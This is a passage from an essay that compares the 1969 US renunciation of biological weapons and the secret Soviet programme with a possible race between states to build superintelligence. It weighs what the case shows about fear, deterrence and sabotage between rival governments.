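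Some American behaviour made the suspicion reasonable. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents where defence required it, and an outsider would have struggled to tell this from weapons work. Wampler mentions that in 1964 a retired head of the American programme said spraying the Soviet Union with brucellosis bacteria could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also disobeyed the president by keeping a small stock of toxins and germs, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. But the CIA's stock became public only in 1975, so its disclosure could not have caused the decision of 1971, though it could have strengthened Moscow's suspicions.

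A deliberate American deception may have done more damage. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the United States, passed Moscow false reports that the Americans had a hidden biological weapons programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the deception was too clever. If Soviet leaders believed the reports, American intelligence was persuading them that the president was lying when he was telling the truth. The deception plausibly contributed to the expansion of the Soviet programme, but this does not show that Moscow would have stopped without it.

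Soviet leaders also had other motives. A small group of influential scientists promoted the programme, and a treaty without inspections gave Moscow a chance to have weapons its rival had given up. The deception could have done great harm if Moscow saw a trust dilemma, but if it saw a prisoner's dilemma, believing Nixon would only have made cheating more attractive. The programme outlasted the Cold War, which fits a prisoner's dilemma better, although large secret organisations can continue long after their original purpose is gone.

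### The comparison with superintelligence

Biological weapons were easy to give up because the United States had a substitute. In the earlier model of the suicide region, with V = 1, C = 3 and a negligible cost of building, a state would prefer that nobody had the technology once the chance of ruin passed 25 per cent. If the technology would add only 0.05 to what the state already has, a 2 per cent chance is enough. If it brings political trouble and no military benefit, the state has reason to give it up without fearing ruin at all. We can therefore learn little from Nixon's decision about how afraid a government would have to be before it gave up a chance at a decisive strategic advantage.

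The United States could also act alone at little risk. Its nuclear forces would survive a Soviet biological attack, so it didn't need to know whether the Soviet Union had stopped its own programme. Wheeler told Nixon that he had no idea what the Soviets had. Nixon promised that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes, but it missed the scale of the Soviet one for most of two decades, and the programme's full size emerged only after scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. A superintelligence project, by contrast, might need to stay hidden for only a few months to give its owner dominance.

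The decision was also reversible. Wheeler considered two or three years a long time to reopen a closed factory, but the United States could have waited because it had other means of retaliating. A government that stopped work on superintelligence and then discovered that its rival had continued might not have time to catch up.

Meselson argued that because biological weapons were cheap, they would help weak states threaten strong ones, so a strong state gained by discouraging everyone from having them. For superintelligence, this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, at least at first, because superintelligence needs huge data centres and one of the two strongest states would probably get it first. Washington would have Meselson's reason to prevent it only if others could soon copy or steal the system cheaply.

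The US decision gives some support to the view that fear can restrain a state without threats. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own initiative, before it had an agreement with the Soviet Union, partly because the weapons could not be reliably controlled. But it lost so little by giving them up that it did not need much fear to do so. The case is also not an example of shared fear, since the Soviet Union had the same scientific reasons to worry about epidemics and developed smallpox as a weapon anyway.

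Soviet behaviour is stronger evidence for the view that states will race despite the danger. The Soviet Union kept competing for almost 20 years after the American programme ended, despite a promise, a treaty and a deadly accident on Soviet soil. The case gives less support to the view that racing is inevitable, because the United States left the race when it saw little to gain.

The case fits the view that fear of a rival's dominance drives states to use force. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can live with many military disadvantages but not with total domination, and Soviet biological weapons never threatened to dominate a country with a nuclear arsenal. After the Sverdlovsk accident, American officials suspected that Moscow was breaking the treaty. The documents in Mauroni's collection show that they complained through diplomatic channels. They did not attack Soviet laboratories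 despite the possibility of an uncontrollable epidemic, which is weak evidence against the idea that fear of ruin makes a government readier to carry out sabotage. The evidence is weak because Washington did not know how large the programme was and an attack on the Soviet Union could have started a nuclear war.

The 1969 renunciation provides almost no test of the claim that deterrence needs a shared fear of losing control, since neither side tried to deter the other's programme by threatening to sabotage it. When Statecraft asked Meselson what the history of chemical and biological deterrence could teach people who worry about AI, he rejected the premise, saying that he had never written about how to deter anyone and that his advice had been "don't have it in the first place".
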